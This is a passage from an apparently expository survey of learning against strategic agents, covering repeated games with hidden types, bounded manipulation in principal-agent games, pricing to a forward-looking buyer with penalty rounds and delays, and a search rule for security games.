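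The learner doesn't actually know the agent's plan, so it can't calculate these probabilities. It can still limit the agent to cav u(p) with a rule that doesn't estimate the agent's type. At equal odds, the defender keeps running averages of what the attacker would have gained if it wanted East and if it wanted West. If only the East average exceeds 0.25, the defender guards East, and if only the West average does, it guards West. If both do, it chooses at random, favouring the warehouse whose average is further above 0.25. Neither type can then average much more than 0.25 in the long run.

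These results assume that the learner sees the agent's moves but not its own losses. If the defender could see a loss on a night when the attacker entered East, it would know at once that the attacker wanted East. The results also assume a very patient agent. Aumann and Maschler defended the use of long-run averages partly on the grounds that players often don't know when a game will end, and that the same strategies are nearly optimal in every game that is long enough. The learner's patience makes no difference. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* proves that, when moves are visible, the agent earns the same against one patient learner as against a succession of learners who each care only about the present.

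Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend the theorem to agents with other long-run aims, such as an investor who also dislikes fluctuations in profit. As long as no finite number of rounds affects the final payoff, the most the agent can guarantee itself is still cav u(p), and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the learner can be worse off than before, because the response that holds the agent to this amount depends on the agent's strategy, which the learner would have to know. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which no single rule works against every strategy.

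### Inferring an attacker's intent

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this theory to computer security. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot share a reward, but in this model a network's defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Only the attacker knows its intent, such as stealing payment details or shutting down a machine. The situation changes as the attack proceeds, and both sides give less weight to later gains and losses.

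If s is the current state of the network and b is the defender's belief about the intent, the value of the game to the attacker satisfies

v(s, b) = max min [expected reward now + γ × expected v(s′, b′)],

where the attacker maximises, the defender minimises, and s′ and b′ are the next state and belief. An attack that reveals the intent may raise the first term, but it changes b′ and so can lower the second. As in Aumann and Maschler's theorem, v is concave in the defender's belief.

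The attacker can work out its strategy from this formula, but the defender can't, because calculating b′ requires knowing the attacker's strategy. The defender instead solves a second game in which the attacker picks its own intent and each intent carries a bonus or a penalty. These amounts take the place of beliefs, and the defender can update them from the attacker's actions alone. Exact solutions would take too long to compute, so Zhang and colleagues approximate both games with a series of linear programs.

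They illustrate the benefit of learning with a thief who visits a museum or a gallery on two occasions. The thief gains, and the guard loses, 2/3 at the museum or 1/3 at the gallery, and half as much if the guard is there. A guard who relies on old records, from when the thief preferred the gallery, waits there both times and loses 4/3 in total. A guard who learns from the thief's choices tosses a coin to decide where to wait the first time, sees the thief go to the museum, and waits there the second time. That guard loses 1/2 on average the first time and 1/3 the second, for a total of 5/6.

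The thief in this example would gain more by hiding its preference. If it visited the gallery first, it would gain only 1/4 from that visit, but the guard would then wait at the gallery and leave the museum unguarded. The thief would gain 11/12 in total, compared with 5/6 when it doesn't hide its preference. Learning from the thief's visits is still better for the guard than relying on the old records, but the guard cannot safely assume that the first visit reveals the preference of a thief that plans ahead.

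In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random networks of each size from 6 to 10 nodes, with ten possible intents. On average, attackers gained less against their method than against a defender that had inferred an intent from past attacks and treated it as fixed. That inferred intent was generally not the attacker's current one, so much of the difference may come from outdated information rather than deception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can deceive for only a limited time before it has to pursue its real goal. This is plausible for a break-in with a limited number of steps. The warehouse attacker never has to reveal its goal, but hiding it wastes half of its break-ins.

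### When manipulation has a budget

In most relationships the two sides' interests only partly conflict, and a response that misleads the learner also costs the agent something. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the learner's loss depends on the amount of manipulation. In their game the learner chooses a number u, the agent chooses a number v, and only the agent knows its type ζ. Their costs are

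learner: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

agent: (ζ − u − v)² + v².

This can be read as a manager (the learner) and a worker (the agent) sharing a job that needs ζ hours. Both dislike leaving hours undone. The worker also dislikes working, and the manager dislikes work by either of them, weighting the worker's hours by β.

The manager commits to a rule that sets its own hours u based on the worker's hours v and its estimate z of the job's size. For β = 3/2, the rule is u = (z − v)/3, so the manager does a third of the work it thinks the worker has left. If the job needs 13 hours and the manager knows this, the worker's best response is to work 4 hours, and the manager adds 3. The manager would choose the same hours if it controlled both of them, so when its estimate is accurate, it loses nothing by not controlling the worker.

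The worker would prefer a different estimate. If the manager thought that the job needed 39 hours, the worker could do nothing and the manager would do all 13. Suppose the worker does m hours more than its best response. For β = 3/2, its cost in that round is

(13/9)m² + (1/13)(z − 3ζ)²,

plus a constant that comes from errors in the manager's observations. The first term is what the worker pays to manipulate, and the second is what it pays because the estimate is below the one it wants. Since z depends only on earlier rounds, manipulation never pays in the round in which it happens.

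The worker has to work harder than it would like to make the job look bigger and raise the manager's estimate. If it adds the same number of hours in every round and the manager averages what it sees, the worker does best by adding 2.4 hours. The table shows the results once the manager's estimate has settled.

| | Honest worker | Worker that adds 2.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate | 13 | 18.2 |
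| Worker's hours | 4 | 5.6 |
| Manager's hours | 3 | 4.2 |
| Hours left undone | 6 | 3.2 |
| Worker's cost | 52 | 41.6 |
| Manager's cost | 78 | 92.6 |

In every round, the worker's cost falls by 20% and the manager's rises by about 19%. In an earlier paper on the same game, *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) found this contrast between honest and strategic agents for a learner that explores for a while and then commits to what it has found. The learner's regret is at most of order √T if the agent is myopic, but a forward-looking agent may prefer to make that regret grow in proportion to T.

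Güçlü and colleagues fill in the range between these cases by giving the agent a manipulation budget, C_T. The expected sum of m² over all T rounds, multiplied by a constant (13/9 in the example), cannot exceed this budget. They measure regret against a learner that knows ζ and faces an honest agent, and prove that the best possible worst-case regret is of order

max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, so the learner loses a small multiple of 14 to an agent with no budget and a multiple of 1,000 to an agent with a budget of 1,000. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the learner's loss does too.

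The log T term comes from noise in the observations, not from strategy. The manager sees the worker's hours with some random error, so after t observations the squared error of the manager's estimate is still about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. Güçlü and colleagues show that the regret can't fall below order log T, even though the way an agent manipulates depends on its type and so carries information that might help the learner.

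The other term comes from imitation. Suppose the manager had a method that estimated every job accurately with little loss. A worker with a 13-hour job could copy a worker with a 14-hour job by adding 6/13 of an hour in each round. The manager would see the same hours from both, apart from random error, so it would estimate 14 hours for both. Copying would lower the worker's payoff by about 0.3 per round, and the higher estimate would raise it by about 3.9. If it copied a worker with a 13.1-hour job instead, it would lose about 0.003 and gain about 0.4. With a lie a tenth of the size, the worker loses a hundredth as much but still gains about a tenth as much, so even an agent that can accept only a small loss can gain by lying. The method therefore can't be accurate when agents respond in their own interest. This argument applies to any way of turning past observations into estimates, so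 better statistics can't solve the problem.

If the budget is proportional to T, the lower limit on the learner's regret also holds when the agent falls short of its best plan by a small enough fixed amount in every round.

A simple rule achieves the best possible order. When β = 3/2, an honest worker's hours are (6ζ − 2z)/13, so the manager can estimate ζ from each observation by adding 2z/13 and multiplying by 13/6. The manager then averages all the estimates so far and, if the average falls outside the possible range, replaces it with the nearest possible value. Any one round's manipulation affects this average less as more rounds pass. Over the whole game, the total squared error from manipulation is at most a constant times the total squared manipulation. The manager doesn't need to know the budget, and as long as the worker stays within it, the guarantee holds even for irrational behavior.

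The result depends on something outside the game to keep the budget small. A worker free to choose would add 2.4 hours in every round, which requires a budget proportional to T. An employer might be able to enforce a smaller budget with audits, but the theory takes the budget as given. Güçlü and colleagues also hold the manager's incentive rule fixed and vary only how the manager forms estimates. Their lower bound on the manager's loss therefore leaves open whether a manager could lose less by changing the incentives.

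### When a little manipulation helps the learner

A larger budget for the agent can reduce the learner's regret when the learner uses a poor estimation rule. Güçlü and colleagues give an example with β = 3/2 in which the learner uses only the latest observation and fails to multiply it by 13/6. If the agent is honest, the estimate averages 6/13, or 0.462, of the true type. The agent wants the estimate to be three times the true type, so it pushes the estimate up, which at first brings it closer to the truth. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average estimate rises to 0.476 of the true type and the learner's regret falls.

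The formula puts the learner's average regret at about 0.1461 per round without manipulation and 0.1457 with this budget, a reduction of only 0.3%, and no other budget does noticeably better. At a budget of 0.01 per round, regret rises to about 0.155. The benefit is small because the agent's extra effort also harms the learner, which cancels most of the gain from the better estimate. When β is 2, the agent's effort harms the learner more, so even a little manipulation leaves it worse off.

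The example shows that manipulation does not always harm the learner. But the learner could do far better by fixing its own mistake. If it used the averaging rule with an honest agent, its average regret would fall towards zero.

### Learning from the agent or from elsewhere

The rate that Güçlü and colleagues found applies to the worst type of agent under a given budget. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) remove the budget and study the case where both sides are equally patient and rational. Each side chooses an algorithm for the whole game, and the two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither side could raise its long-run average payoff by switching algorithms. Each side's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a strategy if it knew the game fully.

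An agent that knows the game can always reach its benchmark in some equilibrium, but in some games no equilibrium lets the learner reach its own, even with unlimited time to learn. The proof uses a game like the following, in which the agent has one of two equally likely types.

| Learner's move | Agent's move | Learner earns | First type earns | Second type earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A | 1 | 16 | 1 |
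| Cautious | B | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Bold | A | −32 | 16 | 0 |
| Bold | B | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first type always prefers A, so a learner that knew it faced this type would be cautious and earn 1. The second type responds to a bold move with B, so a learner that knew it faced this type would be bold and earn 2. The learner's benchmark therefore averages 1.5.

To reach 1.5, the learner has to be bold against the second type nearly all the time, which leaves that type with about 0.1 per round. But the second type can play A in every round, as the first type does. The learner can't risk being bold against an agent that looks like the first type, because it would lose 32 if the agent really were that type. So it stays cautious, and the second type earns 1. Any pair of algorithms that gave the learner 1.5 would therefore give the second type a reason to imitate the first, so no such pair is in equilibrium.

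Commitment would not help the learner in this game. The learner could threaten to be bold occasionally against agents that play A, to make copying the first type less attractive. But the first type would still play A, and each bold move against it would lower the learner's payoff by 33 compared with being cautious. The learner would gain far less than that from the second type, so its best average payoff is 1 with or without commitment.

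A learner that identifies the agent's type may still be unable to use that knowledge to earn more. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add a near-copy of one action for each side, so that the learner's best response to the agent's behavior differs slightly between the types. In one equilibrium of the modified game, the learner identifies the agent's type with near certainty, but it still can't earn 1.5 in any equilibrium. The agent reveals its type only because the learner doesn't use the knowledge against it. If the learner's algorithm switched to bold moves after identifying the second type, that type would do better by hiding.

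The result changes if the learner also receives signals from a separate source that eventually reveal the agent's type, whatever the agent does. The learner can then play its best strategy for the type the signals indicate, and the second type has nothing to gain by copying the first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that such a learner can reach its benchmark in some equilibrium of every game they consider. For example, a firm that learns a supplier's costs from an independent audit can use that information in every later negotiation. If the firm tried to learn the costs from the supplier's bids, the supplier would anticipate this and change its bids.

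The outside signals have to become completely reliable for this guarantee to hold. If the learner gets only one signal, which reveals the type with probability q and is otherwise a random guess, then for any q below 1 the guarantee fails in some game. But these games need more extreme payoffs as the signal improves. With q = 0.9, the payoffs of 16 rise to 304 and the loss of 32 rises to 608. A learner with good outside information may therefore do well in many ordinary games, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every game.

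Earlier research seemed to show that an uninformed learner can always reach its Stackelberg value by interacting with the agent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues trace the disagreement with their own result to assumptions about rationality. In the earlier models, at least one side uses an algorithm that is not its best reply to the other's, usually because the agent is myopic or follows a standard learning rule. In their model, the agent is extremely patient. It cares only about its long-run average payoff, so it loses nothing by hiding its preferences for a million rounds.

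The agent's advantage also depends on knowing the game fully from the start. If both sides have imperfect information, the one that starts out less informed may learn the game first. In one of the paper's examples, a particular action gives the learner a payoff between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so the learner can identify the game by trying that action once. The agent can't identify the game from its own payoffs, which are the same in both, so after that round the learner is the better informed of the two.

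## What does pricing to one returning buyer show?

A buyer who would rather have a good today than next month is easier to learn from than the extremely patient agent in the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Researchers have worked out how much easier in a simple case where a seller offers one unit per round to the same buyer, whose value v lies between 0 and 1 and never changes. The seller names a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts it.

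Online advertising made this case important. Websites sell advertising spaces one at a time by auction, and Amin and colleagues point out that many of these auctions have only one bidder. The website's minimum price is then a take-it-or-leave-it offer to that advertiser, who may want thousands of spaces a day.

### What commitment changes

The economic theory of this problem goes back to *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988), in which the seller knows how likely each value is. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 with probability 75% and 0.4 with probability 25%, there are two rounds, and neither side discounts future payoffs. A seller that commits to charging 0.8 in both rounds expects to earn 1.2.

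Without commitment, the seller can expect at most 1.0 because of the ratchet effect. A third of the buyers with value 0.8 refuse a first price of 0.8, just as some skilled workers refused the employer's offer of 4. After a refusal, the two values are equally likely, so the seller has no reason to cut the price.

In a lecture note with the same title as the paper, Liang ranks the seller's profit in the general model as highest with full commitment, lower with a long-term contract that the two sides can renegotiate, and lowest with no commitment. But a seller that can't recognise returning customers earns the full commitment profit without promising anything. In the example, it couldn't tell who had refused before, so it would charge 0.8 in both rounds and buyers would gain nothing by refusing.

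Predictions for long relationships can be much bleaker for the seller. Patel and colleagues describe an equilibrium from earlier work in which the seller gives the good away every day and never learns anything. It applies when all buyers look ahead, γ is at least 1/2 and values can be as low as zero. They show that this equilibrium disappears once some buyers are myopic. They also find equilibria in which the seller learns and earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could earn with commitment, however few buyers are myopic. The bleak prediction therefore depends partly on which equilibrium the seller and buyers end up in.

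Commitment does not by itself make learning worthwhile. In Hart and Tirole's model, where the seller and buyer are equally patient, the seller's best commitment in the example is to ignore the buyer's responses. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) similarly finds that a seller that can commit to reacting to purchases, but can't reward them with lower prices, does best by posting all its prices in advance.

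Vanunts and Drutsa, in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, show how a seller that is more patient than the buyer can earn more than it would with the best fixed price. Amin and colleagues argue that this difference in patience is realistic in advertising, because an advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its product, while the website can wait for its money. The results below therefore assume that only the buyer discounts the future. They also assume that the seller commits to a pricing rule and does not know how likely each buyer value is.

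### Why binary search fails

If the buyer is myopic, the seller can find her value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, starting with a price of 0.5. Sixteen offers are enough to find the value to within 1/65,536.

Kleinberg and Leighton found a search that loses even less against a myopic buyer. A price slightly above her value loses the whole sale, while one slightly below it loses almost nothing, so the seller should try to avoid refusals. The search starts with a low price and raises it in equal steps until she refuses. Then it returns to the last accepted price and climbs again in smaller steps. The step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Over 65,536 rounds, a buyer with value 0.8 refuses only about five times, and the seller loses about 6 out of a possible 52,429. The search's regret grows in proportion to log log T, and no method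 can do better, even against myopic buyers.

A forward-looking buyer can exploit either search. Suppose her value is 0.8, γ is 0.9 and the seller uses repeated halving. If she responds honestly, the price soon approaches 0.8 and her discounted gains total about 0.36. If she refuses the first offer of 0.5 and accepts everything afterwards, she gains about 3.1. If she instead accepts the first offer and lies later, she gains at most 3.0, because the price never falls below 0.5. After her refusal the price never exceeds 0.5, so the seller loses at least 0.3 per round, or about 19,700 over 65,536 rounds.

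### The lower bound without discounting

Amin and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For any pricing rule, there is a value at which the seller's Stackelberg regret is at least

T_γ / 12, where T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1).

When T is large, T_γ is close to the discounted horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the bound is only about 0.83, however long the relationship lasts. But if the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals T, and the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

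The proof turns the relationship into a single sale. A buyer reports a value, and the seller works out how a forward-looking buyer with that value would respond in every round. The seller then picks one round at random, weighting later rounds less according to γ, and carries out that round's outcome. The buyer's expected gain is her discounted total from the long relationship divided by T_γ. She can't gain by reporting a false value, because a forward-looking buyer with her true value would have chosen the best possible responses.

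Every pricing rule therefore corresponds to a single sale in which the buyer does best by being honest. But in a single sale, a seller that doesn't know the buyer's value can't earn close to that value from every buyer. If it charges 0.5, for example, it earns nothing from a buyer with value 0.49. Even with the best random choice of price, it loses about 0.37 on some buyers. Amin and colleagues use the looser figure of 1/12. They multiply it by T_γ and show that the seller's undiscounted loss is at least as large as the discounted one, which gives the bound.

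The seller can still learn the buyer's value quickly by drawing prices at random and never reacting to her responses, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she doesn't discount the future, any rule that later uses this knowledge to set prices will have a loss proportional to T for at least one value.

### Lowering the price slowly

Amin and colleagues also give a simple rule that works against an impatient buyer. The seller starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and keeps it fixed permanently once the buyer accepts.

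For 65,536 rounds, their formula sets the cut at 1/257 of the current price, or about 0.4%. A myopic buyer with value 0.8 accepts after 58 refusals, at a price of about 0.798, and the seller loses about 200 in total. A forward-looking buyer weighs the 0.8 − p she loses by waiting another round against the gain from a slightly lower price in every later round. At γ = 0.9, that gain is worth 9 × p/257 to her. She accepts after 67 refusals, at a price of about 0.770, and the seller loses about 2,000, which is ten times its loss to the myopic buyer but about a tenth of what it would lose with repeated halving.

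The rule's regret is at most of order T_γ√T, and the seller doesn't need to know γ to use it. However, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) proves that every rule of this type can lose on the order of √T, even to a myopic buyer. The seller goes many rounds without a sale if the price cuts are small, but with large cuts the price may drop well below the buyer's value and stay there.

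### Repeating a refused price

Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead keep a fast search but increase what the buyer loses by refusing. When she refuses a price, the seller offers it again for several more rounds, called penalty rounds, before lowering it. If she accepts in one of them, the seller continues as if she had accepted the first time, so she gains nothing by refusing in only some of them.

To see how many rounds this takes, suppose the price is 0.5 and the seller will never go below 0.3 after a refusal. The buyer's value is 0.8 and γ is 0.9. Let r be the number of rounds at 0.5, including the round in which she first refuses.

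1. If she accepts at once, she gains 0.3 now. She can't lose anything later, since she can always refuse.
2. If she refuses, she buys nothing for r rounds and then gains at most 0.5 per round.
3. Those later gains are worth at most 0.5 × γ^r / (1 − γ) to her now, which is 5 × 0.9^r.
4. A false refusal can't pay if 5 × 0.9^r is less than 0.3. This first happens at r = 27.

The seller therefore needs 26 penalty rounds after the first refusal. In general, if the price is p and can later fall by at most δ, a false refusal can pay only if

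v − p < (v − p + δ) × γ^r / (1 − γ).

No fixed number of rounds deters every buyer from lying. A buyer with value 0.51 gives up only 0.01 per round by refusing 0.5, so she may still lie. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) uses this condition to limit how far a refusal can mislead the seller. With enough penalty rounds, the seller can be sure after a refusal that the value is below p + δ, which is 0.7 in the example. The table gives the number of rounds at the refused price for both purposes.

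| γ | Rounds that make a buyer with value 0.8 honest | Rounds that ensure any buyer who refuses has a value below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 69 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 510 | 528 |

Mohri and Muñoz Medina add penalty rounds to Kleinberg and Leighton's search. The price never rises above one that the buyer has refused, so a successful lie lowers the price for the rest of the relationship. Longer relationships therefore need longer penalties. At γ = 0.9 and T = 65,536, their formula gives about 106 rounds at each refused price, and the seller loses at most about 440 to a buyer with value 0.8. In general, the regret is of order T_γ log T log log T.

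### Letting the price rise again

*Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) introduced a rule that lets the seller recover from a buyer's lie. After the penalty rounds, the seller returns to the last accepted price for a while and ignores the buyer's responses. The seller then raises the price again in smaller steps, and goes past the refused price if the buyer keeps accepting. A lie gets the buyer only a temporary discount, so the penalty doesn't have to grow with T.

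With the refined bound in Drutsa's paper, the regret is at most

(r·v + 4) × (log₂ log₂ T + 2),

where r comes from the last column of the table. For a buyer with value 0.8 and γ = 0.9, this is about 163 over 65,536 rounds. Over 4.3 billion rounds it is about 190. For a fixed γ, the log log T rate is the best possible, since it is also the best possible against myopic buyers.

Drutsa also shows that a seller who doesn't know how long the relationship will last must be able to raise the price above one the buyer has refused. Otherwise, even with penalty rounds, some buyer can make the seller's regret grow in proportion to T by lying a few times at the start and paying less than her value from then on. Mohri and Muñoz Medina avoid this problem only because their seller knows T in advance. Another of Drutsa's rules achieves the log log T rate without ever lowering the price, at least when γ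 is above about 0.62.

| Pricing rule | Order of the regret | Loss over 65,536 rounds (v = 0.8, γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | T | at least 19,700 |
| Slowly falling price | T_γ√T | about 2,000 |
| Fast search with penalty rounds | T_γ log T log log T | at most 440 |
| Penalty rounds, and the price can rise again | log log T for a fixed γ | at most 163 |

*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) states that regret must grow in proportion to T if γ is 1, but need only grow as log log T for any γ below 1. The change is more gradual than this suggests, because the number of penalty rounds grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the seller needs 7,598 rounds at each refused price, and the guarantee allows it to lose about 36,500 of the 52,429 it could have earned.

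The penalty also has to suit the buyer's actual patience. Suppose the seller assumes that γ is 0.75 and offers each refused price for 8 rounds, but γ is really 0.95. If refusing a price of 0.5 lowers it to 0.3 for good after those 8 rounds, a buyer with value 0.8 gains about 6.6 by refusing. She gains at most 6.0 by accepting, since the price then won't fall below 0.5.

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the revenue lost to patient buyers by continuing to sell during the delay. Their seller tests a price and then, whatever the buyer answers, charges a lower price that it expects her to accept. It acts on her answer only after many rounds at the lower price. The waits get longer as the search narrows, but the seller loses less revenue in each round of waiting because the lower price is closer to her value. The regret is of order log T + T_γ log T_γ, compared with T_γ log T_γ log log T for Drutsa's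 method.

Which of the two is better depends on how patient the buyer is. For 4.3 billion rounds, with base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the formulas give about 10,000 for Haghtalab and colleagues and 50,000 for Drutsa if the buyer's horizon is 1,000 rounds, but 34 and 10 if it is 2 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues also have a version for sellers who don't know γ. It runs several searches in parallel with different delays, and its regret is larger by a factor of about log T.

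### When the value is random

An advertiser may value one visitor to a website much more than the next. Amin and colleagues model this by drawing the buyer's value afresh each round from a distribution that she knows and the seller doesn't. The seller now tries to find the best fixed price instead of her exact value. If her values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is 0.5, and it earns 0.25 per round on average.

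Their rule works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The seller first tries every price on a list many times, then charges whichever earned the most for the rest of the phase. The seller repeats the trials to get accurate results and so that the buyer would have to lie in many of them to change the outcome. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains how a seller can limit the number of lies by choosing test prices at random. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 2% fall within 0.01 of the buyer's value. In every other test, a lie costs her at least 0.01.

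Haghtalab and colleagues' method instead drops a price from the list once it is clearly worse than another, and waits before using each response. Its regret is of order √T + T_γ, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and a horizon of 100, this formula gives 1,100, compared with about 2,900 for Amin and colleagues' rule at its best setting. Kleinberg and Leighton's method for myopic buyers already has regret of order √T, so unless the buyer's horizon is longer than √T, most of the loss in the new bound comes from the randomness of her values rather than her lies. The result requires that small price changes have only small effects on demand and that a single price earns the most.

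The best fixed price is a modest benchmark. Patel and colleagues point out that a seller who knows the distribution and can commit can earn almost the buyer's full value, because her total value over many rounds is predictable. Suppose her value in each of 100 rounds is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and she doesn't discount future rounds. Her total will usually be between 44 and 56, so she would usually accept an offer of all 100 units together for 44. A price of 0.5 per unit would earn only about 25. If her value is unknown but the same in every round, a package doesn't help, because her total is as uncertain as her value in one round.

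### Why one good with a fixed value is easy

With one good and a fixed value, the buyer's type is a single number, and each honest answer shows whether it is above or below the price. Small lies also have a limited effect. If a buyer with value 0.52 refuses a price of 0.5, she responds as an honest buyer with value 0.49 would. Haghtalab and colleagues use this to treat an approximate best response as an exact one from a buyer with a slightly different value. The seller can allow for the error by charging slightly less than its estimate, which loses little revenue and makes a sale very likely.

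Much of this is lost when there are several goods. If the buyer refuses to pay 1 for a pair of goods, the seller learns at most that she values the pair at less than 1, not which good she values less, so it may not know which price to cut. Haghtalab and colleagues warn that in games with many possible moves, the approximate best responses can form a complicated set, and a small lie can cause a sudden drop in the learner's payoff.

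A value that changes without a stable pattern causes a different problem. Drutsa's seller treats an accepted price as a permanent lower limit on the buyer's value, which is wrong if her value later falls. If she then refuses a price she used to pay, she may be lying or may want the good less. Values drawn at random from a fixed distribution are manageable because old responses remain useful. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider values that could change in any way, but leave open how to limit the damage from a strategic buyer's lies in that case. They also question whether the case makes sense, since a buyer can hardly plan ahead if she has no idea what she will want.

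## Can a slower learner make honest responses worthwhile?

The seller could discourage a false refusal by offering the same price again, because the buyer could only accept or refuse. A defender with ten targets has no refused price to repeat, but it can wait before acting on the agent's responses, so that an agent that discounts future rewards has less to gain by lying. Haghtalab and colleagues build a general method on this delay by taking a learning rule that works against a myopic agent, making it tolerate small errors, and slowing it down.

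### How long to wait

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the learner waits D rounds before using each response. We can then find, in three steps, the most an agent can gain by lying.

1. Until the delay is over, the learner makes the same moves whether or not the agent lies, so the lie gains nothing in those rounds.
2. After that the lie may change the learner's moves, but the agent can't gain more than 1 per round.
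3. Those gains are worth at most γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1−γ) now, so a lie that costs more than this can't pay.

The agent therefore always gives an approximate best response, with ε = γ^D/(1−γ). To find the delay for a chosen ε, write H for the discounted horizon, 1/(1−γ). Since γ = 1 − 1/H, and 1 − z is never more than e^(−z), γ^D is at most e^(−D/H). It is enough to make H × e^(−D/H) equal to ε, which gives

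D = ⌈H × ln(H/ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

| γ | Discounted horizon | Delay for ε = 0.01 | Delay for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 | 1,152 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 | 13,816 |

Greater patience increases the delay much more than greater accuracy does. Cutting ε tenfold adds about 2.3 horizons to the delay, while a tenfold longer horizon makes the delay more than ten times as long.

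These delays are long enough to deter every lie that loses the agent more than ε, in every game, so a much shorter delay may deter a particular lie. In the original pricing example, at γ = 0.9, the seller could have made the buyer with value 0.8 accept the first offer by postponing the later prices for 20 rounds.

The agent's own impatience therefore supplies the limit on manipulation that Güçlü and colleagues had to take as given.

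### Small lies that do the most damage

The agent can still lie whenever it would lose less than ε by doing so. It knows the learning rule and may pick the lies that do the most harm, so the learner can't expect the errors to average out as random noise would.

A seller facing such a buyer has to charge slightly less than its final estimate of her value and also search more cautiously. When a myopic buyer refuses 0.5, the seller can rule out every value above 0.5. Haghtalab and colleagues' seller rules out only values above 0.75, so each answer removes a quarter of the range instead of half. The search takes more tests, but a buyer who lies only when the price is close to her value can't make the seller rule out her true value.

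How much a small lie matters depends on the game. In strategic classification, an agent changes its own data to get a better score, as a school might coach pupils for a test. A response that is nearly best for the agent changes the learner's loss only slightly in this setting. In a security game, an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets loses almost nothing by switching, but the defender may lose far more at one target than at the other. The defender can protect itself by choosing moves far enough from such points of indifference that any lie would lower the attacker's payoff by more than ε.

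### Using the waiting time

The simplest way to add a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of the learning rule in rotation. If D is 70, the first copy handles rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, and learns only from the responses in those rounds. Each copy has to learn the same answer separately, so the learner's regret can be up to 70 times as large.

The multiplier is smaller when regret grows quickly. In strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues' method has regret of order T^(3/4) against myopic agents. Each of 70 copies runs for T/70 rounds, so the total is 70 × (T/70)^(3/4), or about 2.9 × T^(3/4). For a fast search, whose regret grows only with log T, the multiplier is close to 70.

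Batching is often a better way to delay the learner's use of responses. The learner fixes its moves for a whole batch of rounds and looks at the responses only when the batch is over. Batching alone is not enough, because the last response in a batch could affect the next round. Two copies of the rule can solve this by taking alternate batches, so that at least one full batch passes before a response affects the learner's moves. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this at most doubles the regret.

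Planning in batches also lets the learner play the best move it has found so far while it waits, just as Haghtalab and colleagues' seller charges a lower price between tests. In several games, this means that H adds a separate term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and that term hardly grows as the relationship gets longer.

### Clinch, a search for the best defence

In a security game with n targets, the learner has to find n levels of protection, but each response reveals only which target the attacker attacks. Haghtalab and colleagues' method, Clinch, uses the fact that, among defences that put no protection on targets the attacker would not attack, the best one for the defender is also the worst for the attacker. The defender can therefore find its own best defence by making the attacker's best option as bad as possible.

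Suppose one guard divides its time between targets A, B and C. A successful attack gains the attacker 1 at A, 0.5 at B or 0.25 at C, and the defender does not know these numbers. The simple version of Clinch keeps a minimum level of protection for each target, starting at zero. In each round, it gives every target its minimum and divides the guard's remaining time equally among them. When the attacker chooses a target, that target's current protection becomes its new minimum.

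| Round | Protection at A, B, C | Attacker's expected gain at A, B, C | Target attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.17 | A |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.39, 0.19 | A |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.43, 0.21 | B |
| 4 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.23 | B |
| 5 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.07 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.23 | A |
| 6 | 0.67, 0.29, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.24 | B |

An attack on A in the first round means that A is the attacker's best option against that round's defence. The best defence would let the attacker gain no more than this, so it must protect A at least as well as the guard did in that round. Every later attack sets a minimum in the same way. The share of the guard's time not yet committed to these minimums falls by a third each round, to 9% after six rounds and less than 0.1% after 18. The protection approaches 2/3 at A, 1/3 at B and nothing at C.

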